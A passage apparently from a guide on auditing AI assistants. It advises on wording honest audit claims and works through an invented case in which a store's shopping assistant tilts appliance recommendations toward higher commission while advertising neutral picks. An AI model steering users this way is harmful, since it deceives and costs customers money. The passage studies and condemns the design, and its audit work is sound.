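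A client can also turn an honest result into a misleading advertisement. Suppose the auditor checked only whether a shopping assistant states prices correctly. "Independently audited for fairness" would be badly wrong, and "passed our pricing audit" is not much better, because readers may take it to mean that the prices are good. A better version would be:

> In October 2026, version 3.2 stated the correct price in 498 of 500 tests. We did not test how it chooses which products to recommend.

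The first sentence of a passing verdict gives the property, the version, the date and the result. The second names the omission that readers would most want to know about. The contract should require the client to quote both sentences or neither. Dolphin Treasure's return figure shows why, since the number was correct but the wording around it still gave players the wrong idea.

### A model verdict

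In this invented case, an online store's assistant recommends household appliances and earns commission from their makers. The store advertises that it picks "the best product for you". It gave the auditors its ranking formula and most of its launch records, and let them run an eight-week trial. They split 12,000 customers at random into three equal groups. One group used the normal assistant, another a version that ignored commission, and the third the normal assistant with the commission shown beside each product.

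| Part of the verdict | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 3.2 on the store's US website; household appliances; September and October 2026 |
| Objective found | A mix of predicted customer satisfaction and commission. Managers released new versions only if commission per conversation rose |
| Evidence | The ranking formula, nine launch records and a divergence test in which the auditors swapped commissions between products. In 200 pairs, the recommendation moved toward the higher commission 43 times and away from it 7 times |
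| User effect | Customers of the normal assistant paid $11 more per purchase than those whose version ignored commission (range $6 to $16). They were no more satisfied a month later |
| Effect of disclosure | The normal assistant earned $2.00 more commission per purchase than the version that ignored commission. Showing the commission cut this to $0.50 |
| Standard applied | Deception, judged against the store's own advertising. In a survey of 1,000 customers, 71% believed that commission had no influence |
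| Verdict | **Fail** |
| Confidence | High that commission changes recommendations; moderate on the $11; low on effects beyond eight weeks |
| Not examined | The voice assistant, other product types, other languages, privacy, and two rejected versions whose records the store withheld |
| Triggers for a new audit | A new model or prompt; a change to the ranking formula, launch metric or commission contracts; a doubling of complaints; or 12 months |
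| Payment | The store paid a fixed fee, which made up 6% of the auditors' income for the year |

If commission had no effect, a split as uneven as 43 to 7 would occur less than once in a million tries. The survey provides direct evidence of what customers believed, which was missing in Guy's case. The disclosure result also supports calling the design exploitative, because three-quarters of the extra commission depended on customers not knowing about it.

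The verdict would differ under the other standards. The assistant would fail a duty to serve the user, but the store has not accepted such a duty beyond its slogan. No design ban in this example covers commission. The auditors reached no conclusion on unconscionable conduct because they had not studied whether any customers were unable to protect themselves.

If the store dropped the slogan and displayed its commissions, it might pass the deception standard while still recommending the same products. The auditors should say so in the report, because a store that wants to pass may find it cheaper to change its advertising than its ranking formula. To fix the recommendations, the store can release the version that ignores commission, which the trial has already tested.
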